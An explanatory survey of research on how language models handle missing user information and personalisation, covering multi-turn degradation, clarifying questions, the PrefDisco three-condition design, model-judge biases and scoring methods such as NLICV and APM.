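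In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to collect 60. The five pieces are the question, the reason for making snowballs, the rate at which he makes them, the target and the melting. Laban and colleagues presented each instruction in three ways:

- **Whole:** The model receives the original instruction in one message.
- **List:** The model receives all the pieces as bullet points in one message.
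- **Spread out:** A simulated user reveals the pieces over several turns, no more than one at a time.

The list is the control condition. Splitting an instruction into pieces changes its wording and might lose information, so comparing the whole instruction with the spread-out version would mix the effect of rewording with the effect of spreading. The list has the new wording but arrives all at once. Comparing the list with the whole instruction therefore measures the effect of rewording, and comparing it with the spread-out version measures the effect of spreading.

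Across 15 models, scores on the list averaged 95.1% of the scores on the whole instruction, so rewording did little harm. Spreading did much more. Laban and colleagues summarise the overall fall as one from about 90% to 65%. (They also give an average fall of 39%, which is a relative loss averaged over all models and tasks.) The results for GPT-4.1 show how the control divides up the loss:

| Task | Whole | List | Spread out |
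|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Rewording the request lowered GPT-4.1's score on database queries by 6.5 points, and spreading it across a conversation lowered the score by a further 40.5. A tester who hadn't also tried the list would have attributed the whole 47-point loss to the conversation.

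The 95.1% partly results from how Laban and colleagues chose the items. In trial runs, they discarded any instruction whose list version scored below 80% of the original's score. This is a sensible way to check that no information has been lost, and anyone who copies the design should use it and report how many items it removed.

Early guesses seem to be an important cause of the fall. If the user mentions the melting last in the snowball problem, a model can calculate from the earlier details that the boy needs three hours. The right answer is five hours, because eight of the 20 snowballs he makes each hour melt. On the code and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and problems that prompt early answers may differ in other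 ways.

Better evidence comes from a condition in which the simulated user ended a spread-out conversation by repeating all the pieces in one message. This raised GPT-4o's average over four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when it received only the list. The final message contained the same information as the list, so something in the earlier turns, most likely the model's own premature answers, was still lowering its score.

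The models also became less consistent. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled when its pieces were spread out, so a single run per item would be an unreliable measure of the model's performance.

The pieces in this experiment are details of the task, not attributes of the user, so the snowball problem has the same right answer whoever asks. The simulated user also supplies the pieces whether or not the model asks for them. The fall to 65% therefore measures neither personalisation nor how well models ask for information. The result is still relevant to missing user information because a wrong guess can spoil later answers even after the user has supplied everything.

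### Lost ability or mismatched intent

Laban and colleagues described the models as lost and unreliable. In February 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, replied that the models had not lost any ability. They split the chance of a response *R* to a conversation *C* into two factors and add up over the user's possible intentions *I*:

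P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

The first factor is how well the model carries out a known intention, and the second is how well it infers the intention from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that a fragmented conversation harms only the model's ability to infer the intention. When several intentions are possible, the model answers as it would for an average user. They consider this a rational strategy, because training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones.

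Newer models had the same problem. GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7 with whole instructions to 48.5 with spread-out ones. Liu and colleagues added a second model to rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answered. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6, and two other models also gained about 20 points. A memory system that stored facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, while rewriting raised it to 73.9, so forgetting was not the main cause.

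The argument about ability is convincing, and it fits the earlier experiment, where the same models solved the same problems from a list. Liu and colleagues also claim that better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information about the user's intention. That is true when the user never gives a detail. For example, training can't teach a model whether a stranger who asks about antibiotics is 12 years old. But in this experiment the user has stated every detail by the last turn, so their explanation doesn't apply.

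A training experiment from May 2026 also counts against the claim. In *FOUND IN CONVERSATION*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The models first learned from examples to wait or ask while information was missing. Each model then learned to answer the spread-out version of a problem as its original version answered the list, so no stronger model had to supply the answers.

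After training, the models' scores on spread-out problems reached 92% to 100% of the original models' scores on the list. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 44.7 to 71.7, compared with the original model's 71.5 on the list. The first stage of training alone raised it only to 55.6, and models at that stage tended to wait too long to answer. Telling the models to wait, without training them, helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

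Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, reached 100%, but its own score on the list fell from 60.2 to 52.6, so it had become worse at problems that arrived complete. The test also had only about 100 problems and a cooperative simulated user. Even so, the models learned from their own answers, so they already had most of what they needed to solve the spread-out problems. The low scores before training came mainly from how they handled the conversation. The experiment doesn't show that the trained models would ask good questions about a person, because the missing pieces were again task details.

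### The cost of asking too much

Answering a question takes the user time, so a model shouldn't always ask when a detail is missing. Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the expected result if the model asks and then answers, minus the expected result of its best guess. In the earlier example, 100 people ask about antibiotics, of whom 60 are beginners and 40 are specialists. The best single guess suits 60 of them and asking first could suit all 100, so the question is worth 0.4 successes per person. If 95 were beginners, it would be worth only 0.05. If an extra question bothers a user a tenth as much as a bad answer, asking is worthwhile in the first group but not in the second, although the request is identical. A tester should therefore have some idea of how much users differ before marking a guess as a mistake.

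The complete requests in VagueBench show how easily a model can start to ask too many questions. Zhang and colleagues tried to make Qwen3.5-27B ask more, either with a system prompt that encouraged questions or with training that rewarded questions for recovering missing details. The table shows how often each version asked.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and details missing | Complete request |
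|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompted model asked about complete requests slightly more often than about requests with an unclear goal. The prompt had made it ask more in general, largely regardless of whether anything was missing. A tester who used only vague requests would have wrongly concluded that the prompt had taught the model to notice gaps. The trained model did tell the cases apart, but its training requests came from the same source as the test requests. On ambiguous questions from the dataset that Su and Cardie also used, it asked only 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1% before training.

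*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of conversations in five languages where a user's preference is established, uncertain or revised. In one, a user says she prefers savoury food and later mentions exploring local bakeries, which leaves it unclear whether the preference still holds. The benchmark's seven error types include both asking too much ("over-probing") and failing to ask ("failure to probe").

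Dey and colleagues decided which responses were acceptable by having three people choose between possible replies in each of 500 dialogues. The table shows how often people chose each kind of reply.

| Reply | Preference established | Preference uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% |
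| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% |
| Changes course | 1.2% | 9.5% |

People almost never wanted a question when they had already made their preference clear. When the preference was uncertain, they liked a request for information, a check and a set of options about equally. A test that accepts only questions would therefore fail many replies that people like.

The eight models tested mostly probed too little rather than too much. When the preference was established, 83.1% of their replies were of an acceptable kind, but this fell to 36.9% when it was uncertain. Failure to probe was the most common error with uncertain preferences, accounting for 38.8% of the failed replies. When the models instead chose between four written replies, they picked an acceptable one 82.4% of the time. Two of the four were always acceptable, so guessing would score 50%, and correcting for this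 lowers the 82.4% to about 65%. That is still far above 36.9%, which matches the gap Su and Cardie found between judging and asking.

The models could also write the right kind of reply when Dey and colleagues told them which kind to use, and did so on 95% of turns. General prompting worked less well. For instance, adding examples of good replies improved results by 4.7% when a preference had been revised but worsened them by 3.4% when it was established. As Qwen did when prompted to ask, the models became more cautious everywhere, including where caution wasn't needed.

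A test of missing information should report at least three results: how often the model asks when a detail is missing, how often it asks when nothing is missing, and how well its final answers suit the user. Testers can also combine the first two into a single score by pairing a request that lacks a detail with one that doesn't, and counting the pair as passed only if the model handles both properly. If the test accepts only a question as the right response to a missing detail, a model that always asks and a model that never asks would both score zero. If it also accepts hedges or stated assumptions, testers should count these separately so that readers can see how the model passed.

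The number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of their quality. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to recover missing details by asking a limited number of questions, then compared it with the original model in 456 sessions with 76 people. Each person tried to reproduce a reference image with the assistant's help. People using the trained model came significantly closer to the image while answering fewer questions and spending less time.

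## Separating finding out a preference from acting on it

If a model questions a user and still writes an unsuitable answer, either it did not learn what the user wanted or it learned this and did not act on it. A tester can separate the two failures by running the same request three times with different information about the user. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, use these three conditions:

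- **Baseline:** The model gets only the problem.
- **Discovery:** The model has to learn the user's preferences by asking before it answers.
- **Oracle:** The model gets the problem and the user's full preference profile.

The oracle condition is close to an instruction-following test. The prompt contains the preferences and an instruction to follow them, so the model doesn't have to find them out. It still has to turn an entry such as "language simplicity: 4" into suitable wording, much as it would with a written instruction about tone. A low oracle score therefore suggests that the model can't follow these preferences, or that the judge doesn't recognise when it has.

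The discovery condition keeps the same model, problem, user and scoring rules but withholds the profile. If a model scores 4.5 out of 5 with the profile and 3.3 after asking questions instead, most of the 1.2-point gap comes from not finding out the user's preferences, since the model could write a better answer when it knew them. Some of the gap may come from the conversation itself. A tester can check this as Laban and colleagues did, by also giving the model the user's replies as a list in one message.

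### How PrefDisco scores an answer

PrefDisco takes 100 problems from each of ten benchmarks, in subjects ranging from competition mathematics to medicine and social situations. Li and colleagues had language models invent 100 personas, then matched each problem with ten of them, which gives 10,000 scenarios. The correct answer to a problem is the same for every persona, but the best explanation depends on the persona. For each scenario, a model generated a list of preferences about the explanation, with a weight and a scoring rubric for each.

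In the discovery condition, the tested model has at most five turns. A simulated user answers each question as briefly as possible and never volunteers anything. A model judge, GPT-4.1, then scores the final explanation from 1 to 5 on each preference, and the overall score is the weighted average:

fit = Σ *w*ⱼ × *g*ⱼ

Here *g*ⱼ is the score on preference *j*, *w*ⱼ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a user gives simple language a weight of 0.6 and analogies a weight of 0.4, an explanation that scores 5 on simple language and 2 on analogies gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8.

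In one published scenario, the user is a 70-year-old floral designer from Hanoi with a problem about the percentages of girls and dancers at a school party. She has 23 preferences, including visual explanations and gardening analogies. Claude 3.5 Haiku's baseline answer was a plain step-by-step solution, which scored 2.82. In the discovery condition, the model asked whether she wanted to go through the problem step by step, then asked her to confirm a detail of the problem. Neither question revealed a reason to change the answer. The new solution also left out the final check, and the judge marked it down for depth, so it scored 2.56. When given her profile, the model compared the students to flowers in a bouquet and scored 4.06. It could evidently write the kind of explanation she wanted, but its questions had not revealed that preference.

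The example also shows that the oracle score is very hard to reach. The instructions allow one or two questions per turn, so a model can ask about at most ten preferences, and this user has 23. To match the oracle, the model would have to infer the rest.

### The normalised score and its weakness

Some models write better default answers than others, and some gain more from a profile. To compare them, Li and colleagues calculate how much of the possible gain each model achieves by asking:

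normalised score = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

Suppose a model scores 3.0 at baseline, 3.3 in discovery and 4.5 with the oracle. Having the profile raises the score by 1.5 points and asking raises it by 0.3, so the normalised score is 100 × 0.3 / 1.5 = 20. A score of 100 would mean that asking helped as much as having the profile, and a negative score means that asking made the explanation fit worse. The normalised score for the floral designer's scenario is about −21.

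The measure becomes unstable when the profile barely helps. If the three scores are 3.0, 2.9 and 3.1, the result is 100 × (−0.1) / 0.1 = −100, even though the fit fell by only a tenth of a point. If a second run gave an oracle score of 3.05 instead of 3.1, the result would double to −200, whereas the same drop in the first example would change the result only from 20 to 20.7. When the oracle score equals the baseline, the formula divides by zero, and when it is lower, an improvement from asking produces a negative score.

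Testers should therefore report the three raw scores next to the normalised one, and leave out the normalised score when the gain from the profile is no larger than the variation between runs. They should also average the raw scores over all items before dividing, because otherwise one item with a tiny gain from the profile can outweigh hundreds of others. The main results table in PrefDisco gives only normalised scores, so a reader can't tell whether o3's −50.4 on logic problems reflects a large loss from asking or a small gain from the profile.

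### What the 21 models did

Li and colleagues tested 21 models on the ten benchmarks, and 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%) scored below zero. Sixteen of the 61 were between 0 and −5, so in those cases asking made little difference. The highest score was 40.3, so even the best combination achieved less than half of the gain that the profile made possible. Results varied by subject, with 11 of the 21 models scoring below zero on logic problems but only four on questions about social situations.

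The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, although they had five turns. Li and colleagues treat this as a failing, but their system prompt included the sentence "Start by asking one or two clarifying questions", which may partly explain the low number.

Models that asked more questions tended to fit the user better (r = 0.445), but this doesn't establish that the extra questions caused the better fit. When Li and colleagues made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, more questions improved the fit on social problems but worsened it on mathematics and materials science. A tester who sees a similar correlation can also set the number of questions before concluding that a model should ask more.

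Accuracy on the problems fell from 65.2% at baseline to 61.8% in the oracle condition and 60.1% in the discovery condition. The model asks the user no questions in the oracle condition, so the first 3.4 points of this fall can't be due to conversation. Li and colleagues conclude that adapting to a user's preferences itself lowers accuracy, because a model may have to abandon its usual method, for instance by avoiding calculus for a beginner. The loss was largest on competition mathematics, at 12.1%, while accuracy on commonsense questions rose by 5.4%.

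Their explanation is plausible, but the two conditions differ in more than the profile. The oracle prompt also instructs the model to treat fitting the preferences as its "primary goal", whereas the baseline has no system prompt. A model that put less weight on correctness was arguably following instructions. The profile and this instruction together made models less accurate, but the results don't show how much each contributed. A run with the same profile and an instruction to put correctness first would help to separate them. Whatever the cause, the fit score doesn't include correctness, so testers need to report accuracy as well.

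### Newer models and the same gap

The 21 models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Two experiments from November 2026 use similar conditions with newer models. Narasimhan and Narasimhan (2026), in *τ-Rec-Books*, had four models recommend books from a catalogue of 20,000. Each request came in three versions with the same requirements, such as genre, language and year of publication:

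| What the user reveals | Average success |
|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 97.5% |
| One requirement at the start, the rest if asked | 75.6% |
| At least one requirement never, only a yes or no to proposed books | 28.3% |

The first version works like an oracle condition and the second like a discovery condition. Programs play the user and check each book against the catalogue, so the results don't depend on a model judge.

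Using a search tool with filters, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded every time when the user stated all their requirements, but only 41.9% of the time when it had to ask. The standard prompt already told models to talk with the user to understand their preferences. On a subset of the tasks, Narasimhan and Narasimhan added that the user might have unstated requirements and that the model should ask about them first. Every model then succeeded at least 93.1% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol could therefore ask and use the replies, but often didn't without an explicit instruction. PrefDisco instructs models to ask, so it can't detect this failure. Testers can detect it by running the discovery condition both with and without that instruction.

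These tasks are easier than PrefDisco's in one respect, because a model can learn every requirement the user is willing to reveal by asking a single broad question. They therefore measure whether a model asks, but not how well it chooses its questions.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses planning tasks, such as assigning drivers to routes, where a person knows facts missing from the records. It scores a plan's loss from 0 (the best possible plan) to 1 (a plan nobody could carry out). The difference in loss between the two conditions is the part that comes from the missing facts.

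| Model | All facts given | Has to ask | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

As on RealPref, a small gap between the two conditions can mislead. DeepSeek's gap is slightly smaller than GPT-6.1 Sol's, although DeepSeek's plans were worse in both conditions. The missing facts concern vehicles and schedules rather than preferences, but the same reasoning applies to a personalisation test.

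### A high score without finding out

Asking questions may contribute little even to a high normalised score. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to four of PrefDisco's ten tasks. One language model wrote all the final answers, and only the method of obtaining the user's preferences changed.

| Method | Questions to the user | Normalised score on the four tasks |
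|---|---|---|
| Small model prompted to ask | 5 | 18 to 31 |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 72 to 82 |
| Questions chosen from known patterns in preferences | 5 | 77 to 87 |

The third method learns from other users which preferences go together. If someone rejects a conversational tone, for example, it next asks about formal definitions. On each task it scored only four to six points more than the average profile, which needed no questions. Knowing what people usually want would therefore have earned most of its score of about 80, so that score alone doesn't show how much the questions helped.

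Building an average profile takes data about many users, which a default answer doesn't require. Testers who have such data should run the average profile as a fourth condition and count only the improvement over it as the benefit of asking questions. The size of the effect may differ for real people, since these users are invented. Bose and colleagues also removed very common and very rare preferences from the benchmark, so their figures aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

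### Scoring after every question

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, test discovery in a different way. In this benchmark, published in October 2025, one model plays a user with hidden information, the tested model plays an assistant that asks questions, and a third model acts as judge. There are three tasks:

- **20 Questions:** The assistant has to guess an object, such as an animal or a landmark, from yes-or-no answers. This involves no preferences, so it tests the choice of questions on its own.
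- **Question answering:** The user asks for advice, for example on shopping or medical care, and has one to three hidden preferences.
- **Summarisation:** The user wants a summary of a text and has two or three hidden preferences about it.

After each reply from the user, the assistant also writes a complete answer outside the conversation. The judge checks whether this answer satisfies every preference, and the test ends as soon as one passes. The assistant has up to 20 turns in the guessing game and ten in the other tasks, and fewer turns indicate better questions. In one example, a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine and type of restaurant, then about dietary restrictions, and learned of the preference on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about Indian regions, local dishes and festivals first and needed five questions.

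Tsaknakis and colleagues give the range of success rates as 32% to 98%, though some individual results lie outside it. With three preferences, the four models succeeded 87% to 93% of the time on medical questions but only 17% to 50% on shopping. Each topic had only ten users, so these percentages are imprecise. The models are also small and old, and the strongest are Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

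The benchmark has no baseline condition, so it can't show how often a default answer would have passed. Scoring up to ten answers also gives a model many chances to pass by mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of unsuitable answers and its errors are independent, a model that never learns anything about the user would pass at least once in ten turns about 40% of the time. The judge's reliability is a concern because three other models that reviewed its work on the question-answering task found that it had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

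An extra experiment by Tsaknakis and colleagues partly replaces the missing oracle condition. In the summarisation task, they let the user comment on each draft as well as answer questions. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 100% on patents and from 71% to 98% on Wikipedia articles, which suggests that it could write suitable summaries once it had the user's preferences. However, the user's comments can also correct a draft that leaves out a preference already given, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate finding out a preference from acting on it. In question answering, the most common errors were neglecting a preference after learning it and applying it only in part. A full oracle run would show how much of the failure remains when the model has nothing to find out.

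### What the simulated users and rubrics leave out

Both benchmarks use simulated users with fixed preferences, but real people don't always have an answer ready. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that assistants should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. In its study, people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as the neckline. They could respond in four ways, only two of which counted as a settled preference. A test that draws every reply from a complete profile doesn't include users without a settled preference.

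People also reveal information differently from simulated users. Tang and colleagues found that people who rejected a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Simulated users can also be too agreeable. Bose and colleagues report that a model they had trained invented things the user had supposedly said earlier, and a cooperative simulated user went along with them. Testers should read some of the conversations, since they couldn't detect this from a score alone.

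Another weakness of PrefDisco is that models decided which preferences matter for each problem and wrote the rubrics. To check the first step, Li and colleagues showed three graduate students 20 scenarios with 20 attributes each and asked which attributes were relevant. The students' chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.463, which is moderate. Li and colleagues also report that the students matched their own majority vote 61.5% of the time. This can't be right, because when three people answer yes or no, at least two are always in the majority, so the rate can't be lower than two-thirds. If the figure instead describes how often the model's choices matched the majority, the model did only somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance.

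The baseline answer for the floral designer lost points for having no gardening analogies, but nobody asked a real floral designer whether she would want them in a percentage problem. A low score in any of the three conditions may therefore reflect a doubtful rubric. Testers can reduce this risk by asking people to state their own preferences, or by using requirements that a program can check, as Narasimhan and Narasimhan do.

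### Reading the three scores together

As with CUPID, a single score may be enough for a rough ranking, but finding the cause of a failure requires all three. The table shows seven common patterns with invented scores out of 5, assuming the differences are larger than the variation between runs.

| Baseline | Discovery | Oracle | Normalised | Likely diagnosis | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
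| 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 93 | The model gets what it needs and acts on it | Does an average profile do as well without questions? |
| 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7 | It can act on preferences but doesn't find them out | Did it ask too little, or about the wrong things? |
| 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 | −27 | The conversation made the answer worse | Does it do better with the user's replies in one message? |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0 | It can't act on the preferences, so the test says little about finding out | Can it follow the same preferences as direct instructions, and does the judge notice? |
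| 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0 | The default answer already suits this user | Does it also suit users who want something different? |
| 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 200 | The full profile helps less than a few replies | Does a shorter profile raise the oracle score? |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 50 | Information about the user makes the answer worse, despite the positive normalised score | Are the profile and rubric sound? |

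## Choosing who scores personalised answers

In PrefDisco, models wrote the rubrics and another model applied them, so even a full set of baseline, discovery and oracle scores is only as reliable as that judge. A tester can instead ask a model judge narrower questions, run an automatic check on what the answer implies, recruit human raters, or ask the user.

### Why a program can't decide whether an answer suits someone

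A program can check a word limit using only the text and the number. For a personalised explanation of antibiotics, someone must decide what *r* is for that reader before the program can calculate v(*y*, *r*). Often *r* is something like "easy for a child to follow", which word and syllable counts don't capture well. Two readers can also reach opposite verdicts on the same text and both be right.

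In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried to measure how much people's verdicts differ. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. For each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times, they ranked the models using that user's votes alone and correlated this ranking with the one from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change after every vote, and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry method, which fits a strength for each model to all of a user's votes at once. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1.

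Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail to capture most people's preferences, but noise could explain much of the result. With 20 models, 25 votes give each model an average of only 2.5 appearances. Rankings from so few votes would differ even between people with identical tastes. Both methods used the same votes, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.04 comes from the calculation, not the users. A tester with similar data can split each user's votes in half and rank the models separately from each half. If a user's two rankings agree no better with each other than with the overall ranking, there are too few votes to show anything about individual taste.

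### Model judges that know the user

A tester can give a model judge a profile of the user. *UXBench Pro* tests how often judges, with and without profiles, pick the answers that real users preferred. It has 800 pairs of answers from the logs of a Chinese assistant. For each pair, the user had either chosen between the two answers or had the first one regenerated. General-purpose models that saw the conversation but no profile picked the user's preferred answer 55% to 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A judge trained on users' preferences reached 76.9% without a profile and 81.9% with one. Human annotators averaged 82.7% without profiles, which suggests that most of these choices depended on things any careful reader could notice.

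The profile helped mainly when the user's choice depended on style, where it improved all 19 judges, by 10.7 points on average. When the choice depended on whether the answer recognised the user's situation or underlying need, the profile made the average judge very slightly worse. To check that the trained judge was using the profile's content, the researchers tried an empty profile, which changed its accuracy by 0.1 points, and one with every fact reversed, which changed it by 7.3 points. Giving models more thinking time didn't make up for the missing information, and three of the four tested this way did worse.

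The conclusion about personalisation depends on how much weight each group of users gets. For "expressive" users, who react to answers often, the trained judge chose the answer written with a profile 62.8% of the time. For users who rarely or never react, it did so only 38.1% to 39.5% of the time. They make up about two-thirds of the test, so the overall figure is 45.2%, which suggests that profiles make answers slightly worse. With equal weight for each group, it is 49.9%, which suggests no effect. A report should therefore give results for each group. All these figures are the judge's predictions of what users would like, and quiet users leave little feedback to check them against.

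A model judge's agreement with outside raters can look much better than its agreement with users. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model judge matched the majority view of human annotators in 90.1% of comparisons. The annotators were computer science students who worked from the same written profile as the judge, so the result shows that they and the judge read the profile in much the same way. The user might still have disagreed with both.

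### Answers that only sound personal

A judge may also score an answer higher because it sounds personal. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 requests twice, first normally and then with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. The model had no information about any user either time. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the answers from 1 to 10.

| What the judge rated | Plain answer | Pretending to know the user |
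|---|---|---|
| Personalisation, with no user information | 1.90 | 8.89 |
| Personalisation, given a random set of traits | 4.87 | 5.48 |
| Personalisation, given an invented persona | 0.81 | 1.78 |
| Overall quality | 8.06 | 6.46 |

With no persona to compare the answers against, the judge scored pretended personalisation almost as if it were real. Giving it a persona brought both scores close to the bottom of the scale, as they should be when neither answer fits the person, but it still rated the pretending answers more than twice as high. (An average of 0.81 is possible only if the judge sometimes gave scores below the scale's minimum.) Better writing can't explain the advantage, because the same judge rated the pretending answers lower for quality.

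Testers can run this check on their own judge with little extra work. They add one more system to the comparison, which is told to pretend to personalise its answers but is given no user information. If it scores higher than the same system without that instruction, the judge is giving points for tone, and other systems may be gaining points in the same way.

### Narrower questions

A judge is less likely to make this mistake if it answers questions about single attributes, such as "Does this meal contain meat?", instead of rating how well an answer suits the user. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone for a particular user, a model judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.89. Agreement was probably this high partly because it is easier to check what an agent did on a phone than whether an explanation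 is friendly.

Narrow questions cover only what their writer thought of. As with PrefDisco's rubrics, high agreement on each criterion doesn't show that the criteria matter to the user.

### Checks by textual entailment

Some narrow questions don't need a large model. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and small models can learn to recognise this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification*, use such a model in a method called NLICV. It checks whether the response entails the correct answer to the question, and separately whether it entails the user's preference. A check passes if the model gives entailment a probability of at least 0.5. The two results combine into four outcomes:

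| | Matches the preference | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Personalisation | Generalisation |
| **Wrong** | Sycophancy | Failure |

This keeps correctness apart from fit, so a wrong answer can't make up for its error by appealing to the user.

To test the method, Li and colleagues invented ten users with different interests and used Qwen3-8B to write responses of all four types to exam questions. The best version of NLICV classified 68.4% of them correctly. Four model judges classified 27% to 33% correctly, where guessing would give 25%, and two of them never identified a correct answer that ignored the user's interests. The judges were mostly small models, so stronger ones might do much better. NLICV identified only 43.5% of the personalised answers, the category a personalisation test most needs to get right.

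The method is fast, though slower than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average of 0.07 seconds per item, but its total of 7,826 seconds for 11,440 items works out at about 0.7 seconds per item. The fastest model judge took 21 seconds.

A bigger problem is that an answer can match a user's preference without being what the user wants. Each preference was a topic, and the personalised answers had to explain everything in terms of that topic. For a user interested in economics, one answer discusses ancient Chinese jade discs in terms of resource allocation and wealth inequality. This scores as a success under NLICV, but someone who likes economics may still want a plain answer about jade.

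Entailment checks work best for requirements about content. For example, "This curry contains no nuts" entails that the dish contains no peanuts. But a recipe that lists only safe ingredients might fail the check, because nothing in it rules out other ingredients. Requirements about manner are even harder to check this way. A simple explanation of antibiotics contains claims about bacteria and medicines, but none of these claims entails that a 12-year-old can follow the explanation.

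### Hiding a random link between users and styles

Spohn and colleagues kept the model judge but designed a benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), in which its biases cancel out. APM tests whether a system can infer from how people write which style of answer they want.

It has ten user traits, such as enthusiastic or anxious, and ten answer styles, such as persuasive or gentle. A model rewrites ordinary requests to show the user's trait. A hidden random mapping links each trait to one style and sets whether users with that trait like or dislike it. Enthusiastic users might like persuasive answers in one run and dislike gentle ones in the next.

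Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the user has trait *i*, −1 if the user has the opposite trait, and 0 otherwise. Let *C*ⱼᵢ be 1 if trait *i* makes users like style *j*, −1 if it makes them dislike it, and 0 if the two have no link. The user's preference for style *j* is then:

*p*ⱼ = Σᵢ *C*ⱼᵢ × *a*ᵢ

The judge rates how strongly an answer *y* shows each style, from 1 to 10. If *J*ⱼ(*y*) is the rating for style *j*, the answer's score is:

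score = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ × *J*ⱼ(*y*)

The judge only has to say how persuasive or gentle an answer is. It never has to decide what the user would like.

Now suppose that a model ignores the user's history and writes *y*₀. Its expected score is the sum, over all traits and styles, of:

E[ *C*ⱼᵢ × *a*ᵢ × *J*ⱼ(*y*₀) ]

The mapping is random and independent of the user, the request and the answer, so each term splits into two factors:

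E[ *C*ⱼᵢ ] × E[ *a*ᵢ × *J*ⱼ(*y*₀) ]

Liking and disliking are equally likely, so the first factor is zero, and so is the sum. Any bias in the judge affects only the second factor, so it doesn't change the result. The proof also covers a model that answers enthusiastic messages enthusiastically, because the mapping doesn't depend on the message or the answer.

For example, there might be two traits (enthusiastic and anxious) and two styles (persuasive and gentle). Each trait gets one of the styles at random, and a coin toss decides whether users with that trait like or dislike it. There are then four equally likely preferences for an enthusiastic user. Suppose that the judge scores gentleness too generously, and gives one model's usual answer 6 for persuasiveness and 9 for gentleness. A second model has learned which preference goes with each trait and adapts its answers. They score 8 for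 persuasiveness when the user likes that style and 2 when the user dislikes it. The corresponding scores for gentleness are 10 and 4.

| What enthusiastic users want in this run | Usual answer | Adapted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | +6 | +8 |
| Not persuasive | −6 | −2 |
| Gentle | +9 | +10 |
| Not gentle | −9 | −4 |
| **Average** | **0** | **+3** |

If the judge raised the usual answer's gentleness score to 10, the two gentle rows would change to +10 and −10, and the average would still be zero. The same four cases apply to an anxious user.

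The guarantee holds only on average over many mappings. In a single run where enthusiastic users happen to want gentle answers, the usual answer scores +9 without any adaptation. Spohn and colleagues therefore averaged their results over ten mappings. The theorem also rules out only undeserved credit. A judge that gave every answer 10 for everything would satisfy it, but the adapted answers would average zero too, so a tester still needs a judge that can tell the styles apart. To find one, Spohn and colleagues asked each candidate judge how far an answer followed a style and how far it avoided that style, and looked for judges whose two ratings moved in opposite directions.

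Nobody could guess a random mapping from one person's messages, so each system first trains on 4,000 simulated users and can look up how they would score any answer. It then answers 1,000 new users after seeing two earlier messages from each. APM therefore compares methods of personalisation, since an ordinary assistant without access to the training users has no way to learn the mapping.

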